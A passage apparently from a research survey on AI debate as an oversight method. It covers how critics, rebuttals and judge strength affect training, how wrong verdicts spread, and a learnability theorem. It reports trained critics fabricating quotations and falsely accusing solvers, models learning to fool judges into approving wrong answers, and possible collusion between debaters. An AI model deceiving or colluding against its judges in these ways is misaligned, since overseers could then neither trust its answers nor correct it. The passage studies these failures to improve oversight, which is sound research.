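A critic can also learn to distinguish right solutions from wrong ones and still fail to convey the difference to the judge. Kenton and colleagues trained one critic with correct labels, and it learned to classify solutions as right or wrong well. They rewarded another for leading the judge to the correct verdict, and it improved only slowly. The judge may have been too inconsistent to provide a clear signal, or it may have changed its verdict too rarely. This fits the finding by Elasky and colleagues that a good critic helps only a judge that uses its claims.

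The researchers also tested a solver that they had prompted to give wrong answers, which it did at first. Under both one-speaker and debate training, it learned to ignore the instruction, and its peak accuracy came close to the usual level. Misalignment caused by a prompt is mild, so this result is only weak evidence about a model with a persistent goal of its own.

Matching the rewards to a theory doesn't guarantee good behaviour. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou trained language models on a version of prover-estimator debate, using reasoning tasks about long texts. They report misaligned incentives even though they carefully designed the rewards to fit the theory's assumptions.

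### Why rebuttals can help in training

When researchers tested judges without training the debaters, one critique worked about as well as a full debate. Kenton and colleagues likewise found no benefit from adding a rebuttal in preliminary training runs with their standard judge.

The result changed when they weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than 50 words. The judge then stayed most reliable with a rebuttal, less so with only a critic and least with one speaker. The solver's accuracy followed the same order. With a rebuttal, the weakened judge produced a solver almost as accurate as the one trained with the standard judge and a critic.

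One possible explanation is that training gives the critic time to learn dishonest tactics. Against the weakened judge, the critic made up quotations and falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem. A rebuttal lets the solver point out these falsehoods. An untrained critic probably bluffs less, so the solver has less to correct.

The judge's ability to reason may matter more. The standard judge worked through the solution and critique on its own, and it didn't need a rebuttal even after the critic had trained. An experiment that replaced training with a method that takes less compute also supports this explanation. In *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (2026), the research group Arcadia Alignment had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 50 solutions to each question, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. A weaker judge scored every exchange. The researchers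 then calculated how accurate the solver would be if it made *n* attempts and kept the solution most likely to win.

The judge gave its verdict in a single token, with no room to reason. On programming problems, selecting solutions by this judge's score without a critic raised the solver's win rate but lowered its accuracy. Adding a critic countered this, and adding a rebuttal improved accuracy further. Rebuttals also helped on ARC-AGI-1 puzzles but hurt on formal mathematical proofs. Rebuttals helped even when the critic had not been optimised, so a dishonest trained critic can't fully explain the benefit. The main tests covered only 28 questions.

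Selection pressure could be a third reason. In an ordinary test, a judge that wrongly approves a rare type of solution loses very little accuracy. In training, the solver can learn to write that type of solution for every problem. A rebuttal that makes the judge slightly more reliable might barely change its accuracy in a test but prevent a large loss of accuracy in training. No experiment has yet separated these three explanations.

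The same difference in pressure may explain a disagreement about whether the critic needs training too. Arcadia Alignment found no clear benefit from optimising the critic as well as the solver. In preliminary experiments by Kenton and colleagues, training against a fixed critic worked no better than using no critic, so they concluded that the critic must learn alongside the solver. Choosing the best of 10 or 20 solutions may not turn up the flaws that a fixed critic misses, but a long training run may. Arcadia Alignment also suggests that its test may have applied too little pressure.

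### How a few wrong verdicts can spread

A judge's systematic mistakes are dangerous because the same trick may work on many questions. Kenton and colleagues repeated their experiment with a fifth of the training problems. The model trained on correct answers then did much worse on new problems than on its training problems. The model trained on the judge's verdicts had a smaller gap in reward between training and new problems. The researchers conclude that learning to persuade or fool a judge carries over to new problems more easily than learning mathematics does.

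Adding judges may not stop models from learning to pass off wrong answers as correct. Chenyu Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained models on a judge's approval without debate. On school mathematics problems, with the models' reasoning suppressed, the judge's approval rate rose from 72% to 94% while accuracy stayed at 20%. Mistakes that fooled one judge often fooled other judges too, and a strict panel of judges from three model families still accepted 55% of the wrong answers that training had produced. Training directly on the panel's verdicts didn't fix the problem.

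A panel of judges could still work better if its members heard a critic. Carro and colleagues note that researchers have rarely tested debates with several judges. In the theoretical work they cite, systematic errors by judges let dishonest debaters win, and a more varied panel may reduce that risk.

Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, prove that a few wrong verdicts from the judge can cause many more mistakes by the learner. In their model, the debaters don't know the judge's rule and see only its verdicts, never the correct labels. For any constant *d* greater than 1, there are problems that a learner can solve with at most *d* mistakes if the judge is reliable. If the judge gives *k* wrong verdicts, every learner makes a number of mistakes at least proportional to *d* × *k*.

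Suppose *d* is 10 and the judge gives 1,000 wrong verdicts. Ignoring constant factors, the learner makes at least 10,000 mistakes. In ordinary learning from labels, 1,000 wrong labels would lead to about 1,000 mistakes, plus a term that grows more slowly. The theorem shows that a low rate of judging errors doesn't guarantee a low error rate in the trained model. However, it concerns specially constructed problems, so it can't be used to predict how a language model will behave.

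Lechner and colleagues also construct problems that competing debaters can't learn but that cooperating debaters can learn after a fixed number of mistakes. The cooperating debaters choose arguments that make the judge's verdicts as informative as possible, which requires both of them to aim for the correct answer. Debaters with other aims might collude, so Brown-Cohen and Kenton propose starting debate training before models are misaligned enough to do so.
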